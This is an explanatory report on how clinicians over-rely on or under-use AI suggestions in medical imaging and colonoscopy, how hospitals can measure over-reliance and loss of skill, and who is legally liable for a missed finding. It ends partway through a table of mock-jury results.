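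Readers' average fixation on the false alarms was slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, which the researchers interpret as a quicker and more superficial look. Correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated. If readers had been searching less only because they had seen the mammograms before, their fixations should have changed with correct suggestions too.

The differences are small, however. Over a 25-second reading, 0.03 fewer fixations per second amounts to less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. An average over the whole reading also doesn't show whether the reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may never have looked at it, while others may have looked and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it.

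Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, distinguish between failing to see an abnormality and seeing it but misinterpreting it. They report that misinterpretation accounts for up to 74% of diagnostic mistakes in some types of imaging. If many of the missed cancers in Taib's experiment were misinterpretations, having readers search longer would catch only some of them.

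The same change in gaze can help when the software is right. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent less time looking outside the suspicious areas. The researchers called this a more efficient search, but a radiologist who spends less time on the rest of the breast is less likely to find a cancer there.

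### Ratings that were wrong by one category

In a later experiment, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether it matters when a radiologist sees the software's rating (*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, *European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI ratings, then with AI ratings and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the main results.

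The researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In half of the altered readings, radiologists saw the software's rating before giving their own, and following it counted as automation bias. In the other half, radiologists rated the examination first, and changing a correct rating to match the software's wrong one counted as anchoring.

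| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Anchoring | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Radiologists were almost as likely to be misled when they had made their own decision before seeing the software's answer. Deciding first therefore offers little protection if reviewers can change their decision, but it does leave a record of their original judgment.

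The two least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 25 of their 60 altered readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). The difference is in the same direction as in Dratsch's results, but two people per group are too few to show how much experience helps.

### Did the heatmaps really help?

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. Both error rates roughly halved when radiologists saw a heatmap. In theory, a heatmap could expose a mistake by showing, for example, that the software rated a mammogram as suspicious mainly because of a harmless fold of skin.

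The experiment is weak evidence that heatmaps would reduce automation bias in practice. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same examinations twice and had more experience of the software. They may have remembered some cases or learned to distrust the ratings. The raw counts in the table also imply a 62% reduction in the odds of automation bias, but the researchers' adjusted analysis puts it at only 44%.

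The heatmaps may have been more useful than usual because the researchers created the errors by altering the ratings. The heatmaps came from the AI model, and unless the researchers altered them too, a radiologist could have noticed that a heatmap did not fit its rating. When software makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap and the rating come from the same faulty analysis and may agree.

Dratsch's interface could also display a heatmap, but the radiologists in his study still followed many wrong suggestions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the software's output but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. In RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, the radiologist Yi advises developers to consider how different kinds of explanation affect reliance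 on AI.

### Time pressure and confidence

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions shift estimates in pathology, in which doctors examine tissue under a microscope. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative result.

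The experts made their estimates unaided, then again with AI two weeks later. They worked under a time limit for half the images. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

To measure the influence of advice, researchers can calculate how far someone moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

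A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the software's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the software gives 40%. If the expert gives the two figures nearly equal weight, the final estimate will be just under 30%. Rosbach and colleagues used 25% as the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. If the sample really contains 20%, the expert was right at first to judge it unsuitable but now wrongly judges it suitable, even without accepting the software's figure.

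Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line but the software's estimate and the expert's assisted one were both on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of the assisted estimates. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 36.1% in Pesapane's experiment, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the assisted estimates, including those where the software was right, while Pesapane and colleagues divided only by readings with an altered rating. Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of ratings, so their figure would be about 11% if divided by all readings.

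Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the experts relied more on the software when time was short, and the resulting errors were larger. A hospital that buys AI to speed up reading could therefore make reviewers more dependent on the software if it also allows less time for each case.

Experts who had more experience or had felt confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the software. But experts who felt more confident while using the software relied on it more. Agreeing with it may have made them feel sure, whether or not it was right. If so, asking reviewers to slow down when they feel uncertain would not catch many of the errors caused by wrong suggestions.

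### How reliable software builds trust

In everyday work, reviewers have good reason to trust accurate software. At the rates in the earlier screening example, a radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 4,700 unflagged mammograms from healthy women and six unflagged mammograms from women with cancer. A careful search of an unflagged mammogram would almost always find nothing. If the radiologist missed one of the six cancers, they might hear about it months later or never.

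Dratsch imitated this process in a few minutes with ten correct suggestions. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance may overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

Reviewers may follow wrong suggestions even when they know the software can make mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

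Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when they think it came from a person. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. A radiologist who sees a colleague's opinion first could be misled in a similar way, which is one reason for keeping the two readings in breast screening independent.

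Skilled readers may resist bad advice better than less skilled readers, but it can still harm their performance more. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which an older generation of mammography software raised the sensitivity of the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most skilled by 14.5 points. Skilled readers would find most of the marked cancers anyway, so correct marks help them little, but a missing mark can lead them to miss a cancer they would otherwise have caught. An average over all readers can hide this loss.

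### Would the same thing happen in a clinic?

These experiments don't show how often wrong suggestions mislead reviewers in routine practice. The software was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch's experiment and 30% of all cases in Pesapane's, where half the examinations showed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, partly because his AI system was simulated. Taib's study used real software, but it tested only one company's product and had only ten readers. It also included just six healthy women whose mammograms the software had correctly left unmarked, although such mammograms make up most of a screening radiologist's work.

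If the software made fewer errors in clinical practice than in the experiments, it would mislead reviewers less often. But reviewers might follow a larger share of its errors, because they would have seen it fail less often. The experiments could therefore overestimate how many patients are affected and underestimate the chance that a reviewer misses any particular error.

In the same screening example, the software misses 12 of 60 cancers. If one radiologist reads each mammogram, a rough estimate using the rates in Taib's experiment is that the radiologist would find between eight and nine of those 12 cancers unaided and between four and five with AI, a loss of about four. To offset this loss, the radiologist would have to find about four more of the 48 cancers the software did mark, an increase of 8 percentage points in the detection rate for those cancers.

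The real loss may be smaller, because the cancers that software misses in practice could be harder to see than those in the experiment. Radiologists might miss more of them even without the software.

In MASAI, radiologists with AI still found more cancers overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But Conti and colleagues point out that these radiologists read each examination without the marks before looking at them. The results may not apply to a clinic where the marks appear as soon as the image opens.

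In a large study by Fenton and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, readers were less accurate with older mammography software (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919). Researchers usually blame the programs' technical weaknesses, but Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists' reliance on the software's marks may also have contributed. A comparison of overall accuracy cannot separate the two causes.

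Radiologists in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake, so they might check the software less carefully than they would in the clinic, where a woman could go home with an undiagnosed cancer. But in the clinic they may be tired, interrupted or behind schedule, and Rosbach's results suggest that time pressure increases reliance on the software. Dratsch thought automation bias could be a particular concern in screening because the work is repetitive.

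A wrong AI suggestion can also change what reviewers recommend for a patient, even when their rating is correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, asked trainee radiologists for both a BI-RADS category and a recommendation. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. An experiment that scored only the category would have counted those answers as correct.

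There is even less evidence for other types of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given deliberately wrong suggestions to people performing live ultrasound scans. They move the probe themselves, so a misleading suggestion could affect which images they collect as well as how they interpret them.

### Trusting software too much and too little

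These results need not contradict the experiment on 227 radiologists, who gave the software's predictions too little weight. The same radiologist can show both automation bias and automation neglect, even with a fixed level of trust.

A small shift towards the software's estimate can be enough to cause a missed cancer but too small to prevent a false alarm. Suppose a radiologist recalls any woman whose chance of cancer they put at 5% or more, and always moves 18% of the way towards the software's estimate, the average shift in that experiment. If the radiologist first puts a woman with cancer at 6% and the software wrongly gives 0%, the revised estimate is 4.9% and the radiologist sends her home. If the radiologist first puts a healthy woman at 20% and the software correctly gives 1%, the revised estimate is still 16.6% and the radiologist recalls her unnecessarily.

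Dratsch's results also show signs that radiologists trusted the suggestions both too little and too much. Even when the suggested rating was right, they gave a different, incorrect one about 20% of the time, an error they could have avoided by trusting the suggestion more. Trusting the suggestions less would have helped them with the 12 that were wrong.

The form of the advice probably matters too. The 227 radiologists saw probabilities, which allowed them to adjust their estimates partially, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study had to choose a category. A radiologist undecided between two categories may use the suggestion to choose. In breast screening, a missing mark can also affect how the radiologist searches the image before forming any estimate, and the 18% figure does not measure that effect.

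Trust can also change with use, as it may have among the radiologists in the lung clot study. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally reasonable to give independent advice the same weight as one's own estimate, but people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. The best weight depends on how accurate the advice is and how much of it rests on evidence the reviewer has already considered.

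Telling reviewers to trust the software less could help them find some cancers it missed, but could also lead them to dismiss more of its correct flags. To reduce both errors, reviewers need to recognise the cases in which the software is likely to be wrong.

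## How can a hospital measure and limit over-reliance and loss of skill?

To measure over-reliance, a hospital has to look at what reviewers do when the software is wrong and they would have been right without it. Such cases are rare in routine work, so planting test cases is usually the quickest way to get them. *Deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability after regular use of automated help, is harder to establish. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found adenomas in fewer of their unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced, but later studies in Norway and Japan found no overall decline. Most proposed remedies have little direct evidence behind them.

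### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases. A reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 95% of the time, even without looking at the images. A second reviewer studies every image, wrongly overrules 2% of the software's correct results and corrects 40% of its errors. This reviewer is right 95.1% of the time and agrees with the software in 96% of cases. A hospital therefore can't easily tell from accuracy or agreement rates which reviewer is checking the images.

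The difference becomes obvious in the cases the software gets wrong. The *over-reliance rate* uses only cases where the software was wrong and the reviewer's unaided reading was right:

over-reliance rate = cases with a wrong final decision / all cases where the software was wrong and the unaided reading was right.

A reviewer working unaided might be right on 35 of the 50 cases where the software makes an error. If the reviewer gets 14 of those 35 wrong with the software, the rate is 40%. The other 15 cases don't count, because the reviewer would have got them wrong anyway. A reviewer who always agrees with the software has a rate of 100%.

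Radiologists also change their minds between two unaided readings of the same image. If 10% of a reviewer's right answers become wrong on a second unaided reading, the software may not be the cause of roughly 10 points of that 40%. A careful measurement therefore needs some cases that reviewers read twice without the software.

### How many cases does a hospital need?

At 95% accuracy, 1,000 cases contain only about 50 software errors. Even if the unaided readings were right on all 50, a measured over-reliance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of

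1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.13.

The true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 43%. If only 35 of the errors were usable, the margin of error would be plus or minus 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 320 usable errors, or around 6,500 cases if every error is usable. A hospital would need about 350 usable errors in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% between two years. Errors from the same few reviewers or images give less information than independent ones, so the real margins are wider.

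Missed cancers are much scarcer than this. In the earlier screening example, the software misses 12 cancers among 10,000 women. If readers would find 71% of them unaided, as in Taib's experiment, only eight or nine are usable. Collecting 320 usable cases would mean screening about 375,000 women. The same 10,000 women produce 497 false alarms, so a programme could soon measure how often false alarms mislead its readers, but it could not infer from that how often missing marks do.

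### Four ways to collect the evidence

A hospital can *record a reading before the AI output appears*. It then has the reviewer's decisions from before and after seeing the output, and can calculate the over-reliance rate once it knows the right answer. Reviewers lose any time they would have saved by seeing the output first. In contouring, the first reading would be a full manual outline, which took 45 minutes longer than correcting a draft in the five-centre trial. Doing this for 20 patients a year would take 15 extra hours, so a department could do it for a sample of patients but not for all of them.

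If reviewers read the images before seeing the AI's marks, the hospital may underestimate over-reliance in a department where marks normally appear at once, because a missing mark cannot shorten a search that the reviewer has already finished. Reviewers might also hurry the first reading because they know help is coming, but the evidence on this conflicts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) found no such effect among high-school students reading knee X-rays, whose first readings were right 60.4% of the time whether or not AI advice was due to follow.

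*Planted test cases* are old examinations with a known diagnosis, which the hospital slips into the worklist with a wrong AI output. The OSAIRIS team did this with contours. Fifty planted cases contain as many AI errors as 1,000 routine cases, and at 30 seconds each, reading 320 planted cases would take under three hours. Preparing them takes more work, because staff have to choose plausible errors, confirm the right answers and keep the test results out of patients' records.

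The hospital can show each planted case to half the reviewers with the software's wrong output and to the other half with no output, to find out whether reviewers would have been right unaided. Invented errors may be easier to spot than genuine ones, so images on which the software failed make better tests. Too many planted errors would make the software look unreliable and reviewers more careful than usual.

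*Auditing overrides against later outcomes* uses biopsies, follow-up scans and interval cancers that the health system already records. It takes little reading time, but someone has to link the records, and in breast screening the interval cancers take two years to appear. The main weakness is that over-reliance leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs, and an audit limited to overrides never examines those cases. The audit should therefore also include patients whose disease was found after the reviewer and the software had both called the image normal. Without outcomes, the override rate is ambiguous, as it was in the lung clot study when radiologists began rejecting fewer flags.

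*Time spent per case* is easy to collect because most viewing systems log it. But a quick reading is not always careless. In the experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the students completed 18.8% of their unaided readings in under three seconds, and a disproportionate number of these were of easy images. A reviewer who takes a long time can still over-rely on the software by letting it settle a hard decision. Timing is more useful for deciding whom to test. If a radiologist's time on unflagged scans halves within a year while the time on flagged ones stays the same, the hospital could plant a few test cases to check whether the radiologist has become efficient or inattentive.

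### When the right answer is uncertain

All these methods except timing depend on knowing when the software was wrong. Baltay and colleagues tested how much the results change when the reference answers change. In their study, 51 students read 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, 28 days apart, once unaided and once with AI. The researchers had chosen images on which the software was right only 70% of the time, according to the labels in the public collection the images came from.

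A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same images without seeing those labels. They rated 23 of the 50 as doubtful, a grade between healthy and diseased.

| Reference answers | Images scored | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the public collection | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel, without doubtful images | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The benefit of AI fell from 4.9 points to 2.4. In the main analysis, the 2.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, although it was statistically significant in a secondary test.

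Most of the drop came from leaving out the doubtful images. On the remaining 27, the public labels also gave a small gain that could be due to chance. The developers had trained the software on labels from the same collection, and on the doubtful images it moved students' answers towards those labels, which counted as improvement under the original scoring. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as healthy, the benefit almost vanished, and counting them as diseased also left no significant benefit.

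The panel's answers may be no better than the public labels. Its three members agreed poorly when they graded the images independently, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment shows that the result depends on which reference is used, but it does not show which reference is right.

Baltay and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 15.6% with the public labels to 7.8% with the panel's labels, but they calculated these figures as shares of all readings, including those where the software was right. The over-reliance rate as defined here can be estimated from their counts, assuming that students who changed their answer always moved towards the software's.

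With the public labels, students gave up a right answer 59 times and ended with a right answer on about 367 readings where the software was wrong, which makes 59 out of about 426, or 14%. With the panel's answers, it is 40 out of about 240, or 17%. By this measure, switching from the public labels to the panel's answers raises over-reliance slightly instead of halving it.

The same counts show that under-reliance was a much larger problem. When the software was right and a student's first answer was wrong, the student kept that answer more than 70% of the time under either reference. Training these students to be more sceptical of the software would probably have made them less accurate.

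The students were 15 to 18 years old and had no medical training. Their unaided accuracy on the full set was only about 10 points better than guessing. Radiologists have better reasons to trust their own judgement and are responsible for the result, so the students' rates don't predict what would happen in a hospital. But the scoring problem would still occur with expert reviewers, because it comes from the reference answers.

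A hospital can reduce the problem by planting test cases where a biopsy or long follow-up has settled the diagnosis, and by reporting results for doubtful cases separately. Cases with a settled diagnosis may be easier than average, so the test may understate over-reliance on the AI in difficult cases.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Over-reliance affects decisions made with the software, while loss of skill would also affect patients examined without it, whether on days when it is switched off or at a hospital that doesn't have it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for loss of skill at four Polish colonoscopy centres, which introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

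The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies done in the period of about three months before the software was introduced with those done in about three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
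|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

In the 1,443 unaided procedures, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. This matters because patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

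Doctors showed no similar drop in finding the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per unaided colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, since the average for advanced adenomas could have risen or fallen by about half.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI support made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. This finding is about how doctors behave while using AI, so it points to a possible cause of lost skill but is not direct evidence of the loss.

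### What else could explain the fall?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. As a result, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have worked faster. The researchers could not check whether doctors were hurrying because they had no data on *withdrawal time*, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

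With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before the software arrived. If patients and skills had stayed the same and the software had added 8 points, as in the large meta-analysis of trials, the rate would have been about 36%. A change in patients would explain low rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain both, but only if doctors had become so much less thorough that the software no longer made up for it.

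The two centres with the highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, meaning that the high starting rates may have been partly luck. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The female doctors' larger fall could have the same explanation, since both groups ended at the same rate.

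Zhou says the paper does not make clear whether all the later unaided patients were randomly assigned to that group. She also doubts that the results apply to the United States, where the target detection rate is 35%, well above the 25.7% in the Polish unaided procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation and treats the finding as an early signal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

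van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept that behaviour changed but question whether to call it deskilling. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish figures neither support nor refute this. Better attention to important growths should have raised the number of advanced adenomas, and it stayed flat, but the estimate is imprecise.

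Levartovsky and Kopylov argue in a letter that the loss could be worse for *sessile serrated lesions*, flat growths that are harder to see. The Polish researchers, who had left these lesions out of the detection rate, replied that the idea was plausible and needed testing. They described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Did later studies find the same thing?

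In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

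| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which, given their starting rate, corresponds to a final rate of about 23% to 31%. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for these doctors, but the trial cannot rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points.

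Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after removing the software altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of attention might fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped noticing adenomas that small, the Norwegian trial could not have detected a similar change.

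*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its rooms. As in the Polish study, unaided and AI-assisted procedures took place over the same period. The researchers matched the patients and analysed 2,356 procedures of each kind. In unaided procedures, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and ordinary improvement over three years could hide some loss of skill.

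*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the procedures without AI, doctors found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, and invasive cancers were more than twice as common. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the two groups of patients may instead have differed in ways that the matching didn't account for.

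### Trainees

An experienced doctor who relies on AI could lose the ability to work without it, and a trainee who always uses it may never develop that ability. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that the software could become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it.

The software helps less experienced doctors while it is on. The Norwegian group's detection rate rose by nearly 8 points with AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, also found a benefit for junior doctors. But across all the doctors in that trial, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and the number of advanced ones was similar with and without the software.

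It is unclear whether trainees learn anything lasting from the software. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had a higher overall rate after the software was removed than before they used it, but mainly because those with high rates did more of the later colonoscopies. When the researchers accounted for who did each procedure, the difference almost disappeared. Three of the seven doctors did worse than at the start, two did better and two were unchanged. Some did few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

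These doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, and the Japanese one excluded procedures by novices. So none of the three studies shows what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day. A training programme could find out by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without the software, then testing both groups without it.

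### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output gave radiologists little protection against over-reliance in Pesapane's experiment. The students who read knee X-rays gave up only 14% to 17% of their right answers after deciding first, but that experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's output immediately. Reading first could plausibly protect skill better than it protects decisions, because the reviewer keeps practising the whole task. The colonoscopy studies don't test this, since the software marks polyps on live video.

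*Raising the tool's sensitivity* can reduce the number of cancers that both the software and the reader miss. In the screening example, the software misses 12 cancers. At the rates in Taib's experiment, readers with AI find 39% of these, so about seven go undetected. If better software missed only six, fewer would go undetected even if readers found none of them. A smaller improvement could make the result worse if readers then found a much smaller share of the cancers the software missed. With nine missed, they would have to find at least 19% to keep the number undetected from rising. A hospital that raises sensitivity by lowering the threshold also gets more false alarms.

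*Showing error rates* has mixed support. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers suggest that such nudges might help, citing psychological research that includes an experiment on telling readers that cancer-detection software is fallible. But in the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Reviewers also can't tell from an overall error rate which result to doubt.

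The American College of Radiology (ACR) now offers a calculator that, according to ACR, a practice can use to predict how a commercial product will perform given the disease prevalence among its own patients. These local estimates should be more useful than a manufacturer's average.

*Regular unaided sessions* are the most common proposal for preserving skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the software off. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with formal competence tests. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that a few sessions would be enough. Doctors there still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software after it was introduced, so if deskilling caused the fall in detection, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

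Unaided sessions can also disadvantage patients. If less experienced doctors find polyps of 5 mm or more in 8 more patients per 100 with AI, they will miss some of those polyps when it is switched off for practice. Simulation avoids this, but practising on recorded video does not train doctors to steer the camera. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

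### Monitoring after installation

Professional bodies have begun to expect local monitoring. In 2026, the ACR approved a practice parameter for imaging AI that it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It covers how a facility should govern and select AI products, test them locally before use and monitor their performance afterwards. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) also describes Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor their software.

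A registry of software performance can reveal a drop in the product's accuracy, but a hospital also needs to track how well its reviewers perform. For colonoscopy, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, recommends that doctors become competent in standard endoscopy and learn to recognise the biases that AI can cause and avoid over-reliance. It also recommends that units keep monitoring performance indicators after they introduce AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing results with and without AI as separate indicators. A combined detection rate could stay level while unaided skill declined, because the software would detect lesions that doctors would miss on their own.

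To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, such an audit needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI. At that pace, one doctor would take nearly five years to reach 820, and a rate of 28% based on 42 procedures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A unit can therefore monitor its doctors as a group but should not judge an individual doctor on a few months' figures.

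Individual feedback can still change behaviour, as it did when the radiographers in Cyprus saw how little they had been editing. A hospital could then use planted cases with known answers to check whether the change is an improvement.

For this comparison, a hospital also needs a record of how its staff performed before the software was installed. A few months of unaided results, along with withdrawal times and patient details, would let it check for some of the alternative explanations that the Polish researchers could not rule out.

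## Who is responsible when a reviewed AI result is wrong?

In the United States, legal responsibility for a missed finding rests mainly with the clinician, sometimes with the hospital and seldom with the software company. The European Union has adopted rules that make it easier for patients to claim against the manufacturer. Negligence cases about medical AI are still too rare to show how courts will divide the blame, and much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments with mock jurors. These jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed when the AI had found it.

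### One missed bleed, three possible claims

A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The clot-dissolving drug t-PA may help if a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, but it can make bleeding in the brain worse, so a radiologist first checks a CT scan for bleeding. The radiologist misses a bleed and reports that there is none. The patient receives t-PA and suffers permanent brain damage.

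The case comes from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The AI in that experiment correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. If it had missed the bleed too, the possible claims would be different.

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient suing for negligence in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by providing worse care than a competent physician would in the same circumstances, with the same knowledge and resources. Missing a bleed is not automatically a breach, because even careful radiologists miss faint ones. In the United States, a jury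 usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

The patient may also have claims against the hospital for how it chose, introduced and monitored the software, and against the manufacturer for selling a defective product.

| Claim against | If the AI flagged the bleed | If the AI missed the bleed |
|---|---|---|
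| Radiologist | Dismissed a correct warning without good reason | Missed a bleed that a competent radiologist would have found |
| Hospital | Had no procedure for resolving disagreements with the AI | Did not test or monitor the software, or left too little time for reading |
| Manufacturer | Designed a display that made the flag easy to overlook | Sold software that performed worse than stated, or hid a known weakness |

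When the AI flagged the bleed, the radiologist is usually the obvious person to blame, but it matters when the flag arrived. For the median radiologist in the lung clot study, nearly all alerts came after they had opened the scan. If the flag for this bleed arrived after the radiologist had signed the report, the radiologist had not dismissed it, and the hospital or manufacturer would have to explain the delay.

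One missed bleed doesn't prove that the AI software was defective. A manufacturer that states a sensitivity of 92% has told buyers to expect 8 misses in every 100 bleeds. The patient's lawyer would need further evidence, such as proof that an update had lowered the sensitivity. The patient would also have to show that the radiologist's report would have been different if the AI had flagged the bleed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review of the legal and ethical literature, adds that the opacity of AI makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

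Automation bias makes it harder to establish why the radiologist missed the bleed. They might have found it unaided but searched less carefully because the software had not flagged it. Of the cancers that the software missed in Taib's mammography experiment, readers missed 61% when working with AI and 29% when working unaided. The AI's influence could therefore account for 32 of those 61 percentage points, or about 52% of the misses. American civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so even an effect that large would barely meet the standard. The experiment is also weak evidence about one radiologist reading a brain scan, because it tested ten readers on mammograms.

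### What 1,334 mock jurors decided

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the earlier of two mock-jury experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 US adults read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions, assigned at random, and then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided against the radiologist.

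| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
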